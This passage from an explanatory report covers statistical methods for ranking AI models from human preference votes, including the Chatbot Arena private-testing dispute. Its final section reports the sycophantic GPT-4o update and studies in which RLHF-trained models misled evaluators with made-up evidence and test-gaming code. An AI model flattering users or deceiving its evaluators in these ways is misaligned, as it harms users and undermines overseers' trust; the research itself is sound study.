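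That figure of 77 gives a rough estimate of how close the top two were. Deleting 1% of votes at random shifts the gap between two scores by about a tenth of its standard error. If that changed the leader 23% of the time, the gap must have been about 0.07 standard errors, which is too small to justify confidence that the first model was better than the second, with or without those two votes.

Even a real lead can depend on a small share of the votes. With 10,000 votes, a result of 5,100 to 4,900 is just statistically significant, but removing 201 of the winner's votes, about 2% of the total, reverses it. With a million votes, removing 0.2% would reverse a lead that was just significant. Because this percentage shrinks as votes accumulate, it means little without the number of votes. In a ranking of professional basketball teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

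Huang and colleagues respond that intervals don't solve the problem. On WebDev Arena, for example, one model was alone in first place under the interval rule until they removed 160 votes. They argue that resampling measures how the results would vary if new votes were drawn at random, whereas their test measures how much the existing result depends on a few votes. The distinction is fair, but the interval rule also has near-ties, because whether a model shares first place can depend on whether two intervals just touch. This may be why Search Arena needed fewer deletions under the interval rule than under the plain scores.

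The method is probably most useful for finding votes worth reading. If the billing company found that a few surprising votes, like the two on Chatbot Arena, determined whether A or B ranked higher, its engineers could check whether an answer had been cut off or a voter had been clicking at random. They should exclude every vote with the same fault, including those that helped their favourite. If the votes are sound, the engineers should keep them, treat A and B as tied, and choose on cost or on how often each gives a seriously harmful answer.

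### How votes can go round in a circle

The near-copy effect changes how large a win is, but leaves the better model ahead. Votes can also disagree with a ranking in a more basic way. Suppose the company tests three styles of assistant on three groups of customers:

| Customers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Brief | Thorough | Friendly |
| Group 2 | Thorough | Friendly | Brief |
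| Group 3 | Friendly | Brief | Thorough |

If the groups are equally large, two-thirds of customers (groups 1 and 3) prefer Brief to Thorough, two-thirds prefer Thorough to Friendly, and two-thirds prefer Friendly to Brief. Each customer's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three assistants the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so its output doesn't show how the groups disagree.

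In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when no pair is exactly tied, scores can put the majority's choice ahead in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and they estimate that about 6% of the possible mixtures of those rankings produce a cycle. If people's rankings are random enough, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows.

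Real candidates usually differ in quality, which makes cycles less likely than with random rankings. Cycles seem to matter little overall on Chatbot Arena, where Bakshi and colleagues found that models that allow for them predicted unseen votes hardly better than plain Bradley-Terry scores did. A company with a few thousand votes is also likely to see cycles that aren't real. If three policies are equally good and people vote on each pair separately, chance alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time. The engineers should therefore check that each of the three majorities in a cycle is statistically significant before they worry about the cycle.

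### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose the cycle is real, and that the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of customers. The win rates are then:

| Assistant | Against Brief | Against Thorough | Against Friendly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Thorough | 35% | – | 75% | 55% |
| Friendly | 60% | 25% | – | 42.5% |

The Borda rule ranks candidates by their average win rate, so it puts Thorough first. In the terms used earlier, the anchor is an equal mixture of the other candidates. A company that ranks policies by Bradley-Terry scores is already following this rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for replies to one prompt, and the proof carries over to policies if every pair has the same number of votes. The fitted scores must reproduce each policy's total wins, and a higher score always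 means more predicted wins, so the order by score is the order by wins. For this table, the fitted scores predict that Thorough beats Brief 52% of the time, but it actually wins only 35%.

The Borda rule's main weakness is that its ranking depends on which other candidates are in the test. Suppose the engineers add an exact copy of Thorough. Brief now has two opponents that it beats easily, and its average rises to (65 + 65 + 40)/3 = 56.7%. Thorough draws with its own copy, and its average falls to (35 + 75 + 50)/3 = 53.3%. Brief now ranks first, although no one's preferences have changed. Similarly, if a developer enters 20 similar checkpoints from one training run, the averages mostly measure how well each candidate does against that run.

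A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head. The table has none, since each assistant loses to one of the others. A Condorcet winner may not have the highest average win rate. If Brief beat each of the others 52% of the time and Thorough beat Friendly 90% of the time, Brief would be the Condorcet winner with an average of 52%, but Thorough's average would be 69%. For a company that can deploy only one assistant, there is a good case for Brief, because Thorough's advantage comes entirely from beating Friendly, which the company wouldn't deploy anyway. However, confirming each of Brief's two 52% win rates would take about 4,900 decisive votes, as calculated earlier.

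There can be a clear winner even when the votes contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four options in which the first three form a cycle but the fourth beats all of them, so the cycle only affects the order below first place.

A maximal lottery handles a cycle at the top by choosing a mixture of candidates. Let Mᵢⱼ be the margin of i over j, which is the share of people who prefer i minus the share who prefer j. The lottery gives each candidate i a probability pᵢ such that

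Σᵢ pᵢ Mᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every opponent j

In other words, a candidate drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent. At least one such lottery always exists, and standard software for linear programming finds it quickly. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Thorough beats Friendly by 50 points, Friendly beats Brief by 20 and Brief beats Thorough by 30, so the lottery is

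- Brief 50%
- Thorough 20%
- Friendly 30%

Against Thorough, the average margin is 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.50 = 0, which is an even match. The average margins against the other two opponents are also zero. The candidate with the highest Borda score has the smallest share of the lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it 100%. Adding an exact copy of Thorough would split its 20% between the two copies and leave the other shares unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding an inexact copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original.

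### What happens when researchers use lotteries

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* that a plain lottery can change sharply when the mix of voters changes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, which creates a cycle.

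The change is abrupt. If 51% of voters speak English, model 1 beats both of the others, so the lottery gives it 100%. If 49% do, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery gives 49.5% to each of them and 1% to model 2. The lottery then wins 50% of the time against both model 2 and model 3, while model 1 alone would win 80% against model 2 and 49.4% against model 3. Giving up 30 points against model 2 to gain 0.6 against model 3 is a poor trade.

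Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst-case win rate across opponents and a range of possible voter mixtures. If the mixture in this example could be anything from all English speakers to all Spanish speakers, the robust lottery picks model 1 with probability two-thirds and model 2 with probability one-third. It wins at least 40% of the time in either language against any opponent. Model 1 alone wins only 20% of the time when Spanish speakers compare it with model 3.

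They also tried both kinds of lottery on real votes from Chatbot Arena, grouped by the language of the question. The plain lottery chose a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top of that leaderboard. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries did better than plain ones in their worst language and slightly less well in their best languages. Differences between groups of voters were still a problem in these data. For the five pairs of models that divided voters most, two randomly chosen language groups disagreed about the better model 42% to 47% of the time.

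Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, learn a separate lottery for each prompt or situation. They treat evaluation as a game in which two players each pick a mixture of models and try to be preferred to the other. At the game's equilibrium neither player can do better by switching, and without the smoothing they add to make learning easier, that equilibrium is a maximal lottery. Their test measured how well the best possible opponent, chosen separately for each situation, would do against each method's choices:

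| Method | Ten language models | Five driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lottery for each situation | 69.0% | 53.3% |
| Separate Bradley-Terry scores for each situation | 69.8% | 55.0% |
| One lottery for all situations | 71.2% | 55.3% |

These figures are the opponent's win rates, converted from average margins, so lower is better. Separate lotteries did best, by only about one or two points. With the language models, switching from the single lottery to separate Bradley-Terry scores helped more than switching from those scores to separate lotteries. A company in that position would gain more from scoring each type of question separately than from replacing its scores with a lottery. The preferences came from three external judges, each with a consistent ranking, so the test doesn't show how often real customers produce cycles.

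### Shipping one model

A company could run the lottery by sending half its conversations to Brief, 30% to Friendly and 20% to Thorough. It would then have to maintain three assistants, and a customer who came back the next day might get a different one. If the company can tell which group a customer belongs to, it should give each group its first choice, because everyone would prefer that to a random draw.

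A company that can ship only one model can use the lottery as a shortlist. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing, from the models with a positive probability, the one that is most useful by whatever measure suits the task. The billing company could measure the share of bills explained correctly or the rate of seriously harmful answers. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a developer can also include limits on cost or speed when calculating the lottery.

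The lottery's probabilities are a bad guide to which model to ship. In the example with English and Spanish speakers, model 3 received almost half the probability although model 2 beat it 80% of the time. If nothing else separates the shortlisted models, the company could reasonably ship the one whose worst defeat is narrowest. Brief loses to Friendly by 60% to 40%, Thorough loses to Brief by 65% to 35%, and Friendly loses to Thorough by 75% to 25%, so the company would ship Brief. This choice would give up the lottery's guarantee, since most customers would still prefer Friendly to Brief. The company should ship Brief only if it also beats the incumbent in a direct vote.

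## Picking one winner from many candidates

Suppose the billing company's next training run saves 20 checkpoints, and the company collects 400 votes comparing each one with the incumbent. The checkpoint with the highest win rate may well be the right choice, but its measured win rate is probably too high, even if the voters, questions and scoring are all sound.

### Why the top score is too high

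Take the extreme case where training achieved nothing and every checkpoint's true win rate is 50%. With 400 votes, a measured win rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. Some checkpoints will be lucky and others unlucky, and choosing the highest score means choosing the luckiest. On average, the top score is

50% + m × 2.5 points

where m is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution:

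| Candidates, all truly at 50% | m | Average top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.8% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 54.7% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 55.6% |

A single candidate that won 54.9% of 400 votes against the incumbent would be significantly better by the usual test. With 20 candidates that are actually no better than the incumbent, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 40%.

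More votes help, but slowly. With 1,600 votes each, the best of 20 would still show 52.3% on average. (These figures assume that each candidate gets its own questions and voters. If all of them answer the same questions, they share some of their luck, and the top score is less inflated.)

### Real differences and luck

Real checkpoints differ in quality, so the top one is usually better than average as well as luckier than average. Let s be the standard deviation of the true win rates, e the standard error of the measured ones, and 50% the average. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's averages are

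measured win rate = 50% + m × √(s² + e²)

true win rate = 50% + m × s² / √(s² + e²)

For 20 candidates with 400 votes each, this gives:

| Spread of true win rates (s) | Winner's measured win rate | Winner's true win rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 54.7% | 50.0% | 4.7 points |
| 3 points | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 points |
| 6 points | 62.1% | 60.3% | 1.8 points |

In the middle row, choosing the top scorer gains the company 4.3 points over choosing at random, so testing many candidates was worthwhile. But it would be a mistake to report that the new assistant wins 57.3% of the time, because luck inflates that figure. A related problem is over-optimisation of a reward model, where the search exploits a scorer's consistent errors rather than luck.

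The remedy is to collect new votes for the winner and report only those, because the luck that put it first doesn't affect them. The questions should be new too. If the original set happened to include many questions about late fees, which the winner handles well, reusing it would give the winner the same advantage even with new voters.

Adding the old votes to the new ones would bring back part of the error. Retesting the top three and reporting the best result would too, because if three candidates each have a true win rate of 50% and get 400 votes, the best result will be 52.1% on average. The company can use a second round to choose among the leaders, but it then needs a third set of votes for the figure it reports, which it should set aside at the start.

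### Private testing before Llama 4

The best-known dispute about this problem concerns Chatbot Arena, which lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how developers used this option by collecting 5,864 comparisons from the website from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, it traced 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. These attributions are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who trained it.

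Developers saw the results privately and could choose which variant to publish. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second.

The listed model also wasn't the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to optimise for human preference. Arena then added the downloadable version separately. A fresh set of votes helps only if voters see the model the developer releases.

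Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's variants, so they simulated the gain from private testing. With an average true score of 1200, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single submission would. On Arena's scale, a 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of the time. (A summary box in the paper still gives a larger gain, about 100 points from 10 variants.)

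They also submitted models of their own:

| Submissions | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 and 1052 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 and 1059 | 9 |

The 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. Each score has a margin of error of about 21 points, so two copies of the same model would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who published only the higher score would still move up the leaderboard without improving the model. The 38-point gap is harder to explain by chance. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 72 points, so one variant was probably better, by an uncertain amount.

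### What the two sides disagree about

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from picking the top-scoring variant at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as fresh votes arrive. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

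The operators are right about most of the 50 points. An appendix by Singh and colleagues considers 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, where luck alone gives a standard deviation of 6.3 points. They calculate that picking the highest scorer gains 17.7 points if the variants are identical, and about 56 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. They call all 56 points bias. Both figures are too high because the appendix uses √(2 ln N) in place of m, which overstates the gain for 50 variants. The exact averages are about 14 and 47 points. Of the 47, about 43 are the winner's real advantage and only 4 are luck.

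Luck matters more when there are fewer votes. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average, enough to make an even match look like a 53% win rate.

Singh and colleagues also raise a fairness problem that doesn't depend on luck. In another simulation, the weaker of two model families ranked higher because only its developer could test several variants and publish the best. This is harmless to a user who wants the best available model, but it misleads anyone who uses the leaderboard to judge which developer has better methods. The operators reply that their policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer may test as many variants as the system can handle.

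### Training on the test

Private testing also gives developers data, because every variant receives questions from Arena's users. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% recurred word for word in January 2025.

To measure what such data could be worth, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the website, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

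| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while knowledge stayed about the same. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. It's also unclear how much of the gain is specific to Arena. The Arena data may have been better practice for answering open questions, which MMLU doesn't test. Still, the billing company should keep the questions it uses for ranking out of its training data.

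### Who was making the argument

Several authors on the paper, including the first and last, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Around that time, The Logic reported that Cohere's latest model ranked 19th. The paper discloses this interest and says the study began after the team noticed that one of its models was appearing less often than proprietary ones.

LMArena says it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues list six Cohere models and say the company had tested none privately before their experiments. LMArena also had an interest, since it was defending its own leaderboard. But its reply doesn't dispute the count of 27 Meta variants, and anyone can check the arithmetic of picking the best of many candidates.

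### What Arena had changed by late 2026

The operators initially promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, under which any model that was tested anonymously and later released carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes.

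This is the right remedy for luck, though as of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't specify how many votes are enough. The policy also addresses the confusion over Llama 4 by requiring a developer that releases a model early on Arena to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version it will release publicly. Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different.

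Singh and colleagues mainly demanded that Arena publish every variant's score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its policy sets no fixed limit and still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant during testing. Leaderboard readers therefore can't tell whether a model was its developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

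### Dropping candidates that are clearly behind

Giving 20 checkpoints 400 votes each takes 8,000 votes, and many of them go to checkpoints that looked hopeless after the first hundred. A racing algorithm avoids this by dropping candidates along the way. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, describe a classic version, the Hoeffding race. Applied to win rates against the incumbent, it works like this:

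1. Collect a batch of votes for each remaining candidate.
2. Calculate an interval around each candidate's win rate.
3. Drop any candidate whose upper limit is below another candidate's lower limit.
4. Stop when one candidate is left, or when the votes per candidate reach a cap set in advance.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. It says that a win rate measured on n votes has a chance of at most 2e^(−2nc²) of being more than c away from the truth. Because the race checks many intervals, each one gets only a small share of the permitted chance of error, δ. For M intervals in total, the margin is

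c = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

Say the company allows up to ten batches of 100 votes for each of its 20 checkpoints, so M is 200, and sets δ to 5%. The margin is then 21 points after 100 votes, 10.6 after 400 and 6.7 after 1,000. With at least 95% probability, every interval contains the true win rate, and so the race never drops the best candidate. If several candidates are left at the cap, the company can choose the one with the highest measured win rate. If every interval contains the true win rate, the top-choice regret is at most twice the margin, or about 13 points, and usually much less.

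How many votes a race saves depends on how different the candidates are. Suppose one checkpoint has a true win rate of 62%, nine have 47% and ten have 32%. The race would drop the worst ten after about 200 votes each and the other nine after about 800. It would use about 10,000 votes, compared with 16,000 if every checkpoint got 800. But two checkpoints only 3 points apart would both still be in the race at the cap.

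The winner of a race should also be evaluated on fresh votes, because candidates survive elimination partly by luck. The mix of questions must also stay the same throughout the race. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the mix of tasks changed halfway through, and removing one of four models at that point produced a completely different final ranking.

### Racing without numerical scores

Busa-Fekete and colleagues wanted a race that uses only comparisons between candidates. One of their applications was medical treatment, where it's hard to assign a number to a patient's death. Their race compares sample episodes from two policies at a time, and one policy beats another if people prefer its episodes more often than they prefer the other's.

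Majority preferences can form a cycle, so Busa-Fekete and colleagues rank policies by how many rivals each one beats, which is called the Copeland order. They justify it with the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat every candidate outside it. If there are K candidates and k of them are in the Smith set, each member beats at least the K − k outsiders. An outsider loses to all k members, so it can beat at most K − k − 1 rivals. Members of the Smith set therefore rank above all other candidates. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set.

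The race selects the best of a given set of policies with high probability. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use it inside an evolutionary search, which generates new policies, races them, and uses the best ones to generate the next batch. The search sets the allowed probability of error and limits the number of episodes per policy, so a race between nearly equal policies can't continue indefinitely.

The Copeland order can leave ties. In the earlier cycle of Brief, Thorough and Friendly, each assistant beats exactly one rival, so all three rank equal however many votes the company collects. Comparing every pair also requires many votes, because 20 checkpoints make 190 pairs. The billing company could first compare each checkpoint with the incumbent, then compare the few that do best with each other.

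### Sending votes where they matter

A race gives every surviving candidate the same number of votes, although the only open question may be which of the top two is better. Top-two Thompson sampling concentrates the votes on that question. It keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the candidates' scores given the votes so far. Applied to votes between pairs, it repeats these steps:

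1. Draw a set of scores at random from the posterior and note which candidate comes first.
2. Draw again until a different candidate comes first.
3. Have someone compare those two candidates, and update the posterior with the vote.

In the earlier fit to 600 votes, A's score was 0.26 above B's, with a standard error of 0.12. A random draw would put A first about 99% of the time. B would be first in nearly all the other draws because the incumbent was far behind, so almost every new vote would compare A with B. The company could stop when its votes run out or when the probability that the leader is best passes a threshold such as 99.5%.

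In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues adapt this idea to policies that act over several steps, such as a chatbot in a long conversation. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, keeps one posterior over the reward model and another over how actions change the situation. It combines stored preferences, which may be biased or come from a poor judge, with new comparisons collected only to find the best policy.

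Their guarantee limits the Bayesian simple regret, which is the top-choice regret once the comparisons are finished, averaged over the situations possible under the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing any data). A Hoeffding race instead limits the chance of dropping the best candidate, whatever the true win rates are. The billing company would probably care more about average regret, since choosing a checkpoint half a point worse than the best does little harm. But the average is only meaningful if the prior is reasonable.

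Agnihotri and colleagues report that an efficient approximation of their algorithm outperformed existing methods in simulations and on image generation. The algorithm learns a policy instead of choosing one from a finished list, so the company would mainly borrow the rule for deciding what to compare next.

### Skipping judgments that cancel out

A comparison doesn't need a judge when a checkpoint and the incumbent give identical answers to a question, because the difference between their scores is zero whatever the answer is worth. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, November 2026) turns this observation into a general method.

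For each question, the method groups identical answers and adds up each answer's weight in the requested comparison, for example +1 each time the checkpoint gives it and −1 each time the incumbent does. Only answers with a nonzero total need a score. Zhang and colleagues prove that skipping the others leaves the average difference exactly the same, and that skipping any more could change it unless something is known about the scores in advance.

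Calculating the margin of error can require scoring answers that don't affect the average difference. Suppose the incumbent answers a question with P and then Q, while the checkpoint answers with Q and then P. The average difference is zero whatever P and Q score, but the variation between the two comparisons depends on both scores.

Long answers written independently are rarely identical, so Zhang and colleagues also generate them jointly. The original model writes an answer y with probability p₀(y). If the checkpoint would normally write y with probability p(y), it copies the answer with probability min(1, p(y)/p₀(y)). Otherwise, it draws a different answer from those it is more likely to write than the original model is. Each checkpoint still gives every answer as often as it normally would, but it matches the original model as often as possible.

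In tests on two small models after controlled updates, scores were first reused for repeated answers, and the method then removed 56% of the scores still needed for one model and 90% for the other. In three reinforcement-learning runs, combining linked generation with skipped scores cut total cost by 46% to 51% at similar precision.

These tests used AI judges that gave scores from 1 to 10, but the principle also works for human votes, because two identical answers can be counted as a tie without a vote. It saves fewer votes when answers are longer, because they are less likely to be identical. In the earlier example where the logarithms of the token ratios had a standard deviation of 0.1, linked generation would make about 72% of 50-token answers identical, but only 26% of 500-token answers. For the billing company, this could save a useful share of the votes on B, but almost none on A,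 which is a different model.

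## Testing whether the preferred policy is the better one to deploy

With enough well-run votes, the billing company can measure how often its customers prefer one assistant over another to within a percentage point or two. But it wants the assistant that gets bills right and leaves customers better off, which may not be the one they prefer. More votes of the same kind won't show whether the two are the same.

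### How much a wrong preference can cost

Give each candidate i a judged value Jᵢ, such as its win rate, and a true value Vᵢ on the same scale, which the company would assign if it could see every consequence of deploying i. Suppose the two values differ by at most e for every candidate. Then choosing by judged value loses at most 2e. To prove it, let b be the candidate with the highest true value and j the one with the highest judged value:

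V_b ≤ J_b + e ≤ J_j + e

J_j + e ≤ (V_j + e) + e = V_j + 2e

If voters misjudge each candidate by at most e = 3 points, they could underrate the best candidate by 3 points and overrate another by 3, so a candidate that is 6 points worse could appear equally good. A candidate that voters rate more than 6 points above every other must therefore be the best.

Unlike the sampling error in the racing algorithm's similar limit, e doesn't shrink however many people vote.

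The bound is often too pessimistic, because errors that all candidates share cancel out. The loss is at most

(J_j − V_j) − (J_b − V_b)

which is how much voters overrate the chosen candidate minus how much they overrate the best one. If customers overrate every candidate by 10 points, e is 10 but the ranking is still correct. The danger is that they overrate one candidate more than another, which is most likely if the developer trained that candidate to win approval.

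We can't determine e from the votes, because two assistants could receive identical votes even if one quotes the right amounts and the other makes them up. Telling them apart requires outcome data, such as whether the amount was correct or whether the customer later had to call.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

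| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Live trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so staff changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

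The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which is a good reason to test the finished model as well as each change separately. Because the model was trained partly on user approval, the user trial was a poor independent check. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that flatters people could plausibly do well on all three.

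In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither account gives figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The volunteer trials may help least, since volunteers could easily like the same flattery as other users.

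### Approval can rise without correctness

Sycophancy is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. Wrong answers can be harder to spot, and training for approval can make them harder still. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this directly. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model against a reward model learned from human judgments.)

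In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide whether it was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
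|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the programming task, evaluators therefore overrated the trained model by roughly 14 points more than the untrained one. A company that ranked the two by approval would have seen a large improvement that was mostly false.

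The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs as on the untrained model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.

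When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, correctness did improve and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The models were small by current standards, and the programming reward only imitated the students' checks. The time limits also matter, although three minutes is much longer than the median of 55 seconds that clinicians spent on each MedArena vote.

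### Approval can rise while users do worse

People who have just used two assistants may not be able to tell which one helped them more. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 novices repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The novices used a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. They did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot but rated both equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference.

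With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. Each participant also used the two chatbots on different programs, so they may have blamed a poor result on the program. Real customers are in the same position, since they rarely see how another assistant would have handled their problem.

People sometimes prefer the assistant that serves them worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people who used a non-sycophantic version, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers higher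 (by 9%, according to a 2025 preprint of the same research by Cheng, Lee and colleagues).

These were intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. In a real conflict, it may also be unclear who was in the wrong. The other two experiments avoided that problem by using scenarios in which an online community had judged the person to be at fault, and their effects were larger.

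A longer trial makes the conflict between ratings and outcomes clearer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial in which 1,364 people were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. People with the sycophantic chatbot found its conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This effect is small and came from an exploratory measure, and the time people spent with others didn't change. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most objective advice.

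Feedback from real use shows a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to a partner. Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, including when they seemed to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant. But ratings were much lower than average when users had sent a message or made a decision that didn't reflect their values, which they often said they regretted.

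That difference suggests that people rate an assistant lower once they discover harm. People who vote immediately haven't had time to discover it, and a person who never learns that a belief is false has no reason to complain. But the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, so they can't establish that people prefer harmful replies.

Even acceptance of an assistant's work can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers finished tasks faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. The gap in acceptance could be due to chance (p = 0.19). But programmers accepted 15% of suggestions from GPT-3.5, which also saved them time, so acceptance depended on something besides time saved. Their comments suggested that slower responses and a lack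 of context had put them off the larger CodeLlama model.

### When preferences do track results

Votes are often a good guide when people can see whether the system did its job. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 across voice assistants between users' satisfaction and the share of task steps verifiably completed. There were exceptions, such as a system that completed 64.1% of steps but got a lower satisfaction rating (4.27 out of 6) than one that completed 61.2% (4.43). A company choosing between these two by satisfaction would have given up about three percentage points of task completion, which may be worthwhile for a more pleasant conversation.

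The close match between votes and progress scores in RoboArena points the same way, though the same evaluators gave both.

Even in open conversation, accuracy wins votes. Fradkin and colleagues had an AI judge score the factual accuracy of Arena answers from 0 to 10, then estimated what else affected the votes. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature. For a typical user, with everything else equal and at least one answer acceptable:

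| Comparison | First answer wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 against accuracy of 7 | 57% |
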